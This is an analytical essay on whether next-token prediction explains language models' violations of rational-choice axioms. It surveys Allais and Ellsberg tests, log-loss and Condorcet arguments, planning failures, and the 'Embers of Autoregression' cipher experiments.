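An average over four models doesn't show that the models are alike. An average of 36% could mean that each model violates independence 36% of the time, or that two never do and the other two do so 72% of the time. The similarity of the four averages, from 32% to 36%, isn't much help either, because each rate depends on the amounts, delays and wording the tester chose.

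A model and people can also have similar error totals but make opposite mistakes. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested text-davinci-003, a variant of GPT-3.5, on the Allais problem and found that it violated the independence axiom in the opposite direction to people. Nobandegani and colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature 0 and found no Allais violation. The model calculated each lottery's expected payoff and chose the lottery with the higher one.

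But GPT-4 failed the Ellsberg paradox, which concerns an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Like most people, it preferred betting on red to betting on yellow, but preferred betting on "yellow or black" to betting on "red or black". Adding black to both bets shouldn't change which one is preferred. So related models from one developer differ on independence, and GPT-4 passes one test of consistency but fails a closely related one.

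Models also differ in their attitude to risk. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) fitted a standard psychological model to language models' choices in a gambling task. In that fit, Gemini and one OpenAI model were risk-averse, while Claude, DeepSeek and another OpenAI model were strongly risk-seeking. Neither attitude is an error, but if next-token prediction shaped how models weigh gambles, one might expect them to have similar attitudes to risk.

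*OptimismBench* (2026), which covers five models from Google, Mistral and Anthropic, gives better evidence that models are alike. One of its rules requires a probability to keep moving in one direction as a "dose" in the question increases, and all five models broke it in 28 to 33% of cases. They committed the conjunction fallacy in only 0 to 10%. How alike models look therefore depends on the rule. Four tests on four models are also a small sample compared with the larger surveys.

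### What the models have in common

Even if the four models made the same mistakes, that would give us no reason to blame next-token prediction in particular, because the models also resemble each other in data, architecture and tuning. Researchers usually describe all four as transformers that were trained on huge amounts of human text and then tuned, and Lin describes the same sequence of training for DeepSeek-R1. Three of the four come from OpenAI, which may well reuse data and tuning methods from one model to the next.

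At least six explanations fit the results.

One possible cause of the errors is the next-token prediction objective, because log loss doesn't reward consistent choices. If so, the errors would appear in any capable model trained by next-token prediction, across a wide range of texts and architectures.

A second possible cause is the human text that models are trained on. People make these errors and write about them, and a model that predicts their writing well will reproduce the errors. On this account, models pick up the errors through next-token prediction, but the errors would disappear if the text were more consistent.

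Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that models will copy people even when it makes no sense. They told GPT-4o and Qwen, an open-weight model, about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They added that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people prefer more money. Both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The models were more loss averse when the summary reported a stronger effect, although the research described it as a bias. But the instructions were to use only the information provided, which encourages copying. Yechiam and Tarabeih also put the human behaviour in the prompt, so the experiments don't show how much the models had copied from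 their training data.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that when models predict people's choices, they predict something close to maximising expected value. This doesn't fit simple copying, because a model that had learned human errors ought to predict them. Perhaps the models learned how people describe choices instead, since Liu et al. point out that people also assume others are rational.

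Architecture is another possible cause. All four models may process numbers or the order of options in a way that favours certain mistakes, and another kind of network might not. Post-training could also be responsible, if raters reward caution or confident answers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite work by Itzhak and colleagues, who found that instruction and preference tuning can introduce or strengthen biases, including the certainty effect, the preference for a sure gain that leads people to choose A in the Allais problem. Limited computation is a fifth explanation, and it is most plausible when the tester demands an immediate answer to a question that takes several steps.

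The last explanation is that the errors are noise or artefacts of the test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a harmless artefact. When two portfolios were identical, the models favoured one of the labels, but this bias disappeared as soon as the portfolios differed. A test using only identical pairs would have recorded a violation with no economic consequence.

These explanations can combine. A base model might learn the Allais pattern from human text, raters might fail to notice it, and a prompt that asks for a one-letter answer might leave the model no room to calculate. Sampling would add some violations in both directions.

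A mixture of roles can also look like error. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* considers whether a model samples from several roles, each of them coherent. Suppose 76.5% of a model's answers come from a cautious role that always picks A and C, and the rest from a bold role that always picks B and D. If the model draws a role independently for each question, 36% of its answer pairs will be inconsistent. The study could not distinguish this mechanism from patterns the model had learned from examples of such reversals.

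### Evidence that every explanation predicts

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the violation rates should change our minds. For an explanation H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H)·P(H) / Σ P(E | Hⱼ)·P(Hⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the explanations. To keep the example simple, treat the six as competing accounts of the main cause and give each a starting probability of 1/6, or 17%. Let E be the finding that four tuned models break the rules about a third of the time. If every explanation gives E a probability of 0.7, that factor cancels and the objective explanation stays at 17%. If the objective explanation predicts E somewhat better, at 0.9 against 0.7 for each of the others, its probability becomes

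0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.20

which is a rise of about four percentage points.

More answers from the same models would do little to show which explanation is right. A sample of 1,600 measures the violation rates more precisely than a sample of 160, but it doesn't make those rates more probable under one explanation than another. Adding another tuned transformer trained on similar text has the same weakness.

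By contrast, some results would be hard to explain under the rival explanations. Researchers might remove every example of an error from the training text and find that base models with several different architectures still make that error in the same direction. If this result had a probability of 0.8 under the objective explanation and 0.2 under each rival, the probability of the objective explanation would rise from 17% to 44%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a single experiment that separates the causes can be more useful than many surveys that don't.

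### A tendency that later training can mask

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that next-token prediction gives every capable model a tendency towards these errors, which later training can mask. GPT-4's success on the Allais problem doesn't contradict this claim, because OpenAI had tuned the model. The weaker claim also fits Hagendorff and colleagues' finding, summarised by Andrews, that later generations of models depart less from rational choice. The tendency could also survive preference tuning if raters didn't notice that the model's choices were inconsistent.

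The drawback is that good results from tuned models are no longer evidence against the claim. The claim needs another prediction, and the obvious one is that base models will make the errors at least as often as the tuned models built from them.

The word "mask" also implies that the tendency remains. This is uncertain because, as Lin points out, tuning rewrites the same weights, so an error that disappears may be gone rather than hidden. Anyone who says the error is hidden should be able to bring it back, for example with unfamiliar wording or a little further training on unrelated text.

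Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, compared base and tuned models, but only on transitivity. They gave ten of Meta's Llama models pairs of simple gambles in six formats, for a total of 60,000 choices. To allow for noise, they calculated the probability of the answers if choices were random but obeyed a probabilistic version of transitivity, and the probability if any pattern was possible, including circular preferences. They divided the first probability by the second to get a Bayes factor, and treated a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence of intransitivity.

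Only 11 of their 600 Bayes factors fell below that threshold. All 11 came from tuned models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Song and colleagues suspect that tuning contributed to the violations. Six of the 11 came from the format that combined percentages with dollar signs, so the way a question presents its numbers may matter too.

That is the opposite of what the masking version predicts, but it is weak evidence against that version. A base model that picked at random would also pass, because choosing each gamble half the time doesn't make its preferences circular. Some base models had produced unusable text, so Song and colleagues restricted every model to a one-token answer. The base models may have passed because they had hardly any preferences, not coherent ones. Transitivity also isn't one of the four rules Puutio and Do tested.

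A defender of the masking version must also explain where the lean comes from. If base models learn it from inconsistent choices in human text, the human-text explanation already accounts for the lean. The objective adds to that explanation only if minimising log loss would produce inconsistent choices even when the text contains few of them.

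## What minimising prediction error implies for choices

Minimising log loss can produce inconsistent choices even when every writer in the training text is consistent, but only under certain conditions. These conditions are easiest to see in an idealised model with unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, because limited computation and unfinished training cannot explain any errors it makes.

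### A perfect predictor repeats what writers do

Suppose many people have written down their answer to the first Allais choice, and a share q of them chose A, the sure million. A model that gives A the probability p has an average loss of

L(p) = −q·log p − (1 − q)·log(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. Because the curve bends upwards everywhere, that point is the minimum. If 80% of writers chose A, a model that gives A a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives A 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.93, because its loss is so high on the one writer in five who chose B. Log loss therefore penalises a model for giving the majority's choice a higher probability than the share of writers who made it, even when that choice is right.

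The result holds for any number of possible continuations. The average loss equals the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce, plus the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. The loss is therefore lowest when the two distributions match.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows how well a pure imitator can do. If several experts answer the same questions equally often, the ideal predictor's distribution over answers is the average of theirs. Sampling from that distribution at temperature 1 earns the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

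### Errors that most writers share

Suppose 80% of writers take A, the sure million, in the first Allais choice and 80% take D, the 10% chance of 5 million, in the second. At least 60% must have chosen both, since only 20% rejected A and only 20% rejected D. The ideal model gives A and D a probability of 80% each. If a tester asks the two questions in separate conversations at temperature 1, the model picks A and D in 64% of trials and B and C in 4%. Both pairs violate independence, so the violation rate is 68%. At temperature 0 the model always gives its most likely answer, so it picks A and D and violates independence every time.

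The majorities don't have to be large. If 60% of writers choose A and 60% choose D, as few as 20% of writers may be inconsistent, yet the model at temperature 0 violates independence in every trial.

Log loss explains why the model copies the 80%, but the increase from 80% to 100% comes from the temperature, which someone sets after training. The direction of the error comes from the writers, so this argument supports the human-text explanation more than the claim that the objective causes the error.

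It also implies that a model at temperature 0 should either always or never violate independence on a given pair of questions. If Puutio and Do's models worked this way, the average violation rate of 36% would have to come from sampling, or from differences between questions or models.

### Errors that cancel out

Picking the most likely answer works like a majority vote, which removes errors that writers don't share. If chess players each find the best move 40% of the time and play each of six worse moves 10% of the time, a model that predicts them perfectly finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0.

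Zhang and colleagues tested this on real chess games. They say a model shows "transcendence" when it scores higher than the best of the experts it learned from. They trained small transformers on games from Lichess, an online chess server, written out as lists of moves. The models predicted these lists one character at a time and never received the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of strength.

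At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the weaker one at about 1450. They exceeded their players' ratings only at low temperatures. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model limited to 1000, Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

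The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less than those in the other two sets. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a noisy version of one rated 2000. When most players make the same mistake, a majority vote over their moves can't correct it.

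Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, made the errors independent. They invented a set of facts and 100 simulated writers, each of whom knew 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong at random. They then trained a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on these writers' paragraphs. It answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to the writers' 20%. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a vote won't always help. A model may still learn the right answer if experts write more than other people about what they know.

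These results predict that a model choosing between gambles at low temperature will make fewer random errors than people do but show the same systematic errors at least as strongly. GPT-4's success on the Allais problem doesn't fit this prediction, and neither do most of the mistakes that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi collected, but both results come from tuned models.

### Inconsistency without an inconsistent writer

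A majority vote can be incoherent even when every voter is coherent, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three writers each wrote a third of the text, and they rank A, B and C as follows.

| Writer | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Ben | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Cara | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

Ann, Ben and Cara each have transitive preferences. The ideal predictor of all three writers gives a probability of two thirds to each of the choices A over B, B over C and C over A. At temperature 0 it makes these choices every time, so a trader could use the money pump on it but not on any of the writers.

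The cycle disappears when the context shows who is writing. Suppose all three questions come up in one conversation and the model has already chosen A over B. Only Ann and Cara prefer A to B, so B and C are now equally likely to be chosen next. If the model picks B, the writer must be Ann, and A over C follows with certainty. If it picks C, the writer must be Cara, and C over A follows. Either way, the three answers form a coherent ranking. A description of the writer can also break the cycle. If it raises Ann's probability to w and leaves the other two equally likely, C over A has a probability of 1 − w, so the cycle breaks once w is above one half.

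Testers often ask each question in a new conversation to keep one answer from influencing the next. This also removes the context that would have kept the model's answers coherent. Fixing one role for a whole batch of questions, as Andrews advises, restores some of that context.

In the Allais problem, by contrast, a writer who satisfies the axioms and isn't indifferent chooses either A and C or B and D. If the same group of consistent writers answers both questions, the share choosing A must equal the share choosing C, so the majority is consistent too. But different people may write about different gambles. Suppose cautious writers, who choose A and C, make up 70% of those who discuss sure sums, perhaps in columns about pensions, and bold writers, who choose B and D, make up 70% of those who discuss long shots. The model at temperature 0 then picks A and D, even though every writer is consistent.

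So log loss can lead to choices that no single writer would make. This supports Puutio and Do's claim only in part, because the result depends on the mix of writers. The cycle disappears if Ben writes most of the text, and the Allais pattern disappears if cautious people write about both kinds of gamble. There is therefore no reason to expect these errors in every capable model. Cycles also seem rare in practice, judging by Song and colleagues' tests.

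### When a model acts on its own predictions

Predicting a choice well is different from choosing well, as Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations*. In their simplest example, one box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. The ideal predictor therefore gives each box a 50% chance of being opened and, once it sees which one the expert opened, a 100% chance that the prize is inside.

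Those are perfect forecasts of the expert. But if the model chooses the box itself, it picks at random, predicts the prize with certainty and finds a frog half the time. It has treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. The calculation it learned is

P(prize | box) = Σ P(prize | place, box)·P(place | box)

where the sum runs over the two possible places. For a choice made without the expert's knowledge, the last factor should be P(place), which stays at one half whatever box the model opens. Ortega and colleagues write this as P(prize | do(box)). The "do" indicates that the model has intervened and has not merely watched someone else.

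They call the mistake self-delusion, and it can build up over repeated choices. In another example, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Before the first round, the model gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it happens to play machine 3. If it treats that choice as the expert's, the probability for machine 3 rises to 60% before the machine has paid anything. Suppose the machine then pays nothing. The probability becomes

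(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 1/3

so a loss has left the model more confident in machine 3 than it was at the start. If it had ignored its own choice and learned only from the loss, the probability would have fallen to about 8%. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds with each method. The model that learned from its own choices settled on a wrong machine in two runs, while the corrected version ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three.

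A language model's own words enter its context in the same form as text written by others. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was. The model may therefore treat its guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeat the name with more confidence.

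Self-delusion is unlikely to explain Allais violations. Ortega and colleagues note that it matters little when the model's observations reveal most of the hidden information, and the Allais questions state every prize and probability. The hidden variable is the writer's taste, so treating earlier answers as evidence about it makes the model more consistent, as it did with Ann and Cara. Self-delusion could better explain errors in repeated games and long conversations, where a model might become more confident in a plan because it has already recommended it.

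Douglas and colleagues describe a related error about the model's own future moves. In their game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with hearts wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from people who choose at random, and a prompt then asks it to continue a winning game. Among the random players, those who started with diamonds won only a quarter of the time, because most of them chose hearts later, while those who started with hearts won half the time. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with hearts.

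The ideal predictor reproduces that proportion. At temperature 0 it always starts with hearts and wins half its games. If it started with diamonds, it would always win, because every winning game that starts with diamonds continues with diamonds. It starts with hearts because the people in its data who started with diamonds usually failed to continue with them. Douglas and colleagues call this "predictor-policy incoherence" and argue that it makes models too conservative.

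A larger model or more games by the same players wouldn't help, since the forecasts are already perfect. Training the model on its own winning games does help. In this example, one round raises the probability of starting with diamonds from 1/3 to 1/2, and the next two raise it to 2/3 and then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this training leads to the best strategy in the limit. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own output, so post-training may remove an error that prediction alone would leave. Of the arguments considered so far, this one comes closest to identifying an error caused by prediction itself, but it requires a task with several steps and data from players who often fail to finish what they start.

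### What training on correct prefixes can miss

A real model may never reach the lowest possible loss. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that critics often confuse generating text by next-token prediction with learning by it. A common criticism of generation is that a model with a 1% chance of error at each token has about an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. This criticism assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well and makes errors only when it generates text. A program that checked its work and backtracked could correct many of those errors.

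Writing one token at a time does not rule out planning. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A good enough next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any distribution of texts, including texts by people who plan ahead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan are more worried about learning. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written different ones. They built a path-finding task to show how this can go wrong. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central point, as in a star. The model is given the links in shuffled order, along with the centre and the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to that end. Only the first step is hard, because the arms look alike near the centre. The easy method is to start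 at the goal and trace the links back.

Training on correct prefixes makes this method hard to learn. Once the model is given the correct first point, it can find the second by looking up a single link, and each later point the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. The model quickly learns the lookup and gets nearly every token right. After that, only predicting the first point can teach it to trace the path. It gets that point right only if every step of its hidden calculation is right. With five steps and ten candidate operations for each, there are 100,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one does no better than a guess.

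In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, transformers and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, fitted 200,000 training examples but chose an arm at random on new graphs. With five arms, they were right about a fifth of the time. They learned the task when they were trained to write the path backwards. Hiding the correct prefixes during training also worked on some of the easier graphs. The failure occurred on the kind of problem the models had been trained on, whereas McCoy and colleagues argue that a model's performance depends on how often a task appeared in its pretraining data.

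Researchers disagree about how general the failure is. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, first reproduced it, then found that small changes, such as hiding or replacing some of the earlier tokens during training, made the task learnable with ordinary next-token prediction. He calls the original claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", although success became rarer as the graphs grew. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again reports chance-level results on the original form of the task.

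Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained models to predict the list of links as well as the path, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. Left-to-right transformers learned the task, but the number of examples they needed rose steeply with the size of the graph. Diffusion models, which can fill in text in any order, needed far fewer because they started at the goal and worked back. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a similar backward method in transformers trained to predict two tokens ahead.

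Larger models can look somewhat further ahead without writing anything down. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found that a tiny transformer could learn to look three steps ahead. GPT-4o and a Qwen model reached five after further training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from a few examples in the prompt. After only 20 training updates, models trained to write out the backward path first solved graphs that needed 20 steps.

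A model that always finds the right arm would still have the lowest loss on this task, so log loss doesn't make the failure inevitable. The failure comes from the objective combined with how the examples present the problem and whether the model can write down its steps. None of these experiments used gambles. Their results, like the limit on a transformer's layers, are more relevant to long games than to comparing two lotteries.

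### The opposite conclusion from the same objective

Teo also begins with next-token prediction, but concludes that models should come closer to the rational standard than people do. His argument is about strategic games, and he divides each decision into two parts:

human decision = classical solution + δ

model decision = classical solution

The classical solution is what the standard theory of the game prescribes, and δ is how far people depart from it. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, the classical responder accepts any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the sum. Teo attributes δ to people's limited computation. A model avoids this limit when it retrieves the solution from textbooks, papers and exam answers, so he predicts that its δ will be about zero for well-known games. For new games, he expects the model to have its own δ, with a different pattern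 from the human one.

Teo proposes four tests to distinguish a human δ from a model's, and from noise:

- Regress δ on features of the game, such as the stakes, the wording and whether the opponent is identifiable. A structured δ should vary with them.
- Check whether δ is skewed in the direction that a proposed cause predicts, with a skewness above 0.5 in size. If loss aversion is the cause, the skew should reverse between gains and losses.
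- In repeated games, check whether each choice depends on the previous one after allowing for the state of the game. It should for people but not for models.
- Present the same game in at least five equivalent wordings. The human δ should stay stable, while behaviour that a model copies from its training text should change.

He adds that researchers running experiments with new games should first search the major public training datasets to make sure the games aren't in them.

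Teo hasn't run these tests and presents no new data. His survey of fifteen studies relies largely on published abstracts, which rarely give the size of the difference between models and people. Some of those studies support him. One found that models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of the Ultimatum Game, and another found that models played closer to equilibrium than people did in a guessing game. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. The classical solution is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were. That result is hard to reconcile with a model that retrieves the textbook answer, because the Prisoner's Dilemma is perhaps the best-known game.

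The definition of δ is another weakness. Teo defines it as the gap between what people do and the classical solution, so any systematic human departure counts as δ, whatever its cause. He acknowledges that this makes the existence of δ trivial and says that its structure is what matters. But he also allows models of limited reasoning to replace equilibrium as the baseline where equilibrium describes people badly. Each replacement changes the size of δ and possibly its structure.

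The wording test is also hard to interpret, because people's choices sometimes change between equivalent descriptions, as Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem shows. If a model's choice changed with the wording, Teo could cite the result as evidence of retrieval, while Puutio and Do would count it as a violation of framing invariance.

The training text contains both textbook solutions and ordinary behaviour, and the context determines which the model predicts. Suppose 70% of texts that begin like an exam question on the Prisoner's Dilemma end in defection, and 40% of those that begin like a story about two old friends do. At temperature 0, the ideal predictor defects in the exam and cooperates in the story, even if the payoffs are identical. Teo could cite the exam answer and Puutio and Do the story answer, but the same objective produces both.

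## Errors predicted from the objective and then tested

If next-token prediction can explain both a textbook answer and its opposite, it is too easy to fit to errors that researchers have already found. A better test is to derive an unexpected error from the objective and then look for it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression* with tasks such as decoding a simple cipher, where anyone who knows the rule can apply it to any message.

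McCoy and colleagues ask what habits a model would keep from being trained to predict internet text. They compare these habits to human back pain, which people get because they walk on two legs with a body plan that evolved for walking on four. A network trained to predict text and then used to decode messages might show similar traces of its origin. They call these traces "embers of autoregression", autoregression being another name for next-token prediction.

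### Why a likely answer should be easier

The main example is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and moving the letters another 13 places restores the message. People use it online to hide spoilers.

A model that decodes a message has to find the most probable answer given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | input) = P(input | answer)·P(answer) / P(input)

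The denominator is the same for every candidate answer, so only the other two factors affect the ranking. P(input | answer) measures how well a candidate fits the coded message. P(answer), the prior, measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text.

A rot-13 message has only one correct decoding. The first factor, the likelihood, is zero for every other candidate, so exact inference gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, however rare that text is. The prior affects the answer only if the model estimates the likelihood imperfectly.

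Suppose a word in the message decodes to "chanted", and the network's reading of the letters favours "chanted" over "changed" by 20 to 1. If both words were equally likely in that sentence, "chanted" would have a probability of 20/21, about 95%. But if "changed" is 100 times as likely there, the odds become 20 to 100 and the probability of "chanted" falls to about 17%, so at temperature 0 the model writes "changed". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network should behave like a system that calculates these two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

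Even a perfect predictor goes wrong in the voting cycle and the game of hearts and diamonds, but it would decode every message correctly unless the people who wrote the training text decoded badly. Minimising log loss on human text explains why wrong answers lean towards common phrases. Without decoding mistakes in that text, though, the network gives wrong answers only if it has not fully minimised the loss.

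That shortfall could come from having too few layers to decode a message in one pass, or from too little training on the task. Rot-12 takes as many steps as rot-13, so a model that can decode one and not the other has enough layers for both. But rot-13 is over 100 times more common in internet text, so getting better at it lowers the average log loss by over 100 times as much as the same improvement on rot-12. If the network has capacity for only one of them, learning rot-13 is the bounded-optimal choice for predicting text. It's unclear whether capacity is the constraint, since one general rule for all the shifts might take up less of it than separate rules for the common ones.

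McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is likely text. They also predicted higher accuracy on common tasks, because more training examples make a model better at estimating how well an answer fits the input. They expected the probability of the input to matter less, and mainly on tasks that require memorized information about that particular input.

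### Ciphers, lists and Pig Latin

The preprint covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. McCoy and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), and tested all five models on 11 tasks at temperature 0.

To vary the probability of the answer without changing the work needed to reach it, the researchers started with sentences from a news site. They used another language model to replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, counted in letters or tokens. Then they shuffled the words, leaving the first and last in place. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The same letter-by-letter procedure decodes both sentences.

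GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones, and it shows similar gaps on other tasks. The counting figures come from Ku and colleagues.

| Task for GPT-4 | What varied | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words in order | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
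| Count letters | Frequency of the number (30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Frequency of the variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The probability of the answer had a statistically significant effect in every combination of model and task except Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where the model scored zero throughout, and Claude 3 on acronyms.

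The wrong answers also fit the derivation. McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences and changed one word in each to something grammatical but improbable. When decoding the altered sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the original, likely sentence more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 wrote "changed" when the message said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons". It may instead have left one letter undecoded, since rot-13 turns t into g. GPT-4 also decoded a rot-10 message about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be". If a model can't decode a message at all, every candidate fits about equally well, and a famous quotation has a high prior.

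Models also did better on tasks that are more common in web text, and this effect was just as clear. Cipher shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in a large sample of web text. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages at each of these shifts and fewer than 3% at any of the other 22. It could multiply by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did badly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. All five models were better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order, which is about 150 times rarer in web text. However, Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, so a model trained on next-token prediction can learn a more general method.

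As predicted, the probability of the input had little effect on most tasks. The exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, where the date can't be worked out from the name, so a model must have seen it.

GPT-4 may have scored 97% on lists of 30 because it favours that number when it is unsure, which is still what the derivation predicts. The score doesn't show that GPT-4 counts to 30 especially well, since a model that answered "30" for every list of roughly that length would score 100% on lists of 30 and zero on lists of 29 without counting either. Across lists of 1 to 100 words, GPT-4's accuracy was more closely related to how common the number is (a rank correlation of 0.84) than to how large it is (0.70).

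These experiments come closer than any survey of violation rates to testing how training on text affects a model. But they don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models text to be sensitive to the probability of text, and any system that learns statistically to be sensitive to the frequency of a task. A diffusion model trained on the same text should therefore show both sensitivities. The models they tested had been instruction-tuned, but they left the effect of that tuning for later work. They also didn't give people the same tasks. People find improbable sentences harder to process too, so part of the effect may not be specific to machines.

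### The same trends in o1

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in September 2024. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. For example, it was 99.9% correct when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% when using the first letter, as is usual. But its accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely.

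If a model gets nearly everything right, its accuracy can't differ much between common and rare tasks, so McCoy and colleagues made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It did about as well on rot-12 ciphers as on rot-13 when the hidden message was likely text, but worse on rot-12 when the message was unlikely. Bayes' rule would predict this pattern, because a likely message can make up for a poor reading of the letters.

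OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it took. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more on rot-12 than on rot-13, and far more on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, even though its accuracy was almost the same within each pair. For the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts hardly differed.

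Longer reasoning doesn't always mean that the right answer is improbable text. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that reasoning models wrote more about questions on which people's judgements varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for Gemini 3. Token counts are a reasonable measure of difficulty for coded messages, which have one correct reading. But sensible people disagree about gambles, so a long chain of reasoning about one might mean that the options are about equally good.

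The gains fit the idea that part of the shortfall is computational, but o1 differs from GPT-4 in its training as well as in how much it writes. The journal version of the original study offers a cleaner comparison because it also asked GPT-4 to decode ciphers step by step, with the weights unchanged. Accuracy rose substantially, but GPT-4 still did better on common shifts and likely messages. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this bias could enter while the model writes its reasoning, since that is also generated text, or when it settles on a line of reasoning because the answer looks plausible.

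### Evidence from later models

GPT-4 and o1-preview are old models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. No one seems to have published a rerun of the original tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, but several related experiments bear on whether the trends persist.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked GPT-4o to decode 25 English texts and 25 strings of nonsense words written in a Caesar cipher. When it was free to write out its working, GPT-4o decoded all the English texts at a shift of 3, 80% at a shift of 6 and 68% at a shift of 9, compared with 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense strings. It did better with real words at every shift, but only with real words did it do best at 3, the common shift. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of some English words. Nonsense also breaks into tokens differently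 from English, which may have widened the gap.

In another condition, GPT-4o had to write out the table of letter substitutions before giving its answer. It almost always wrote a correct table, yet on English texts it got only 10% of its answers right at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9, counting encoding and decoding together. So when GPT-4o failed, it had usually written out the correct rule but not applied it correctly.

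*CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark used to test models including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, reports that names were often decoded incorrectly with two of its ciphers. This is consistent with models making more errors when the correct answer is less probable, since names are hard to guess from the surrounding sentence. However, names can also be hard to decode for other reasons.

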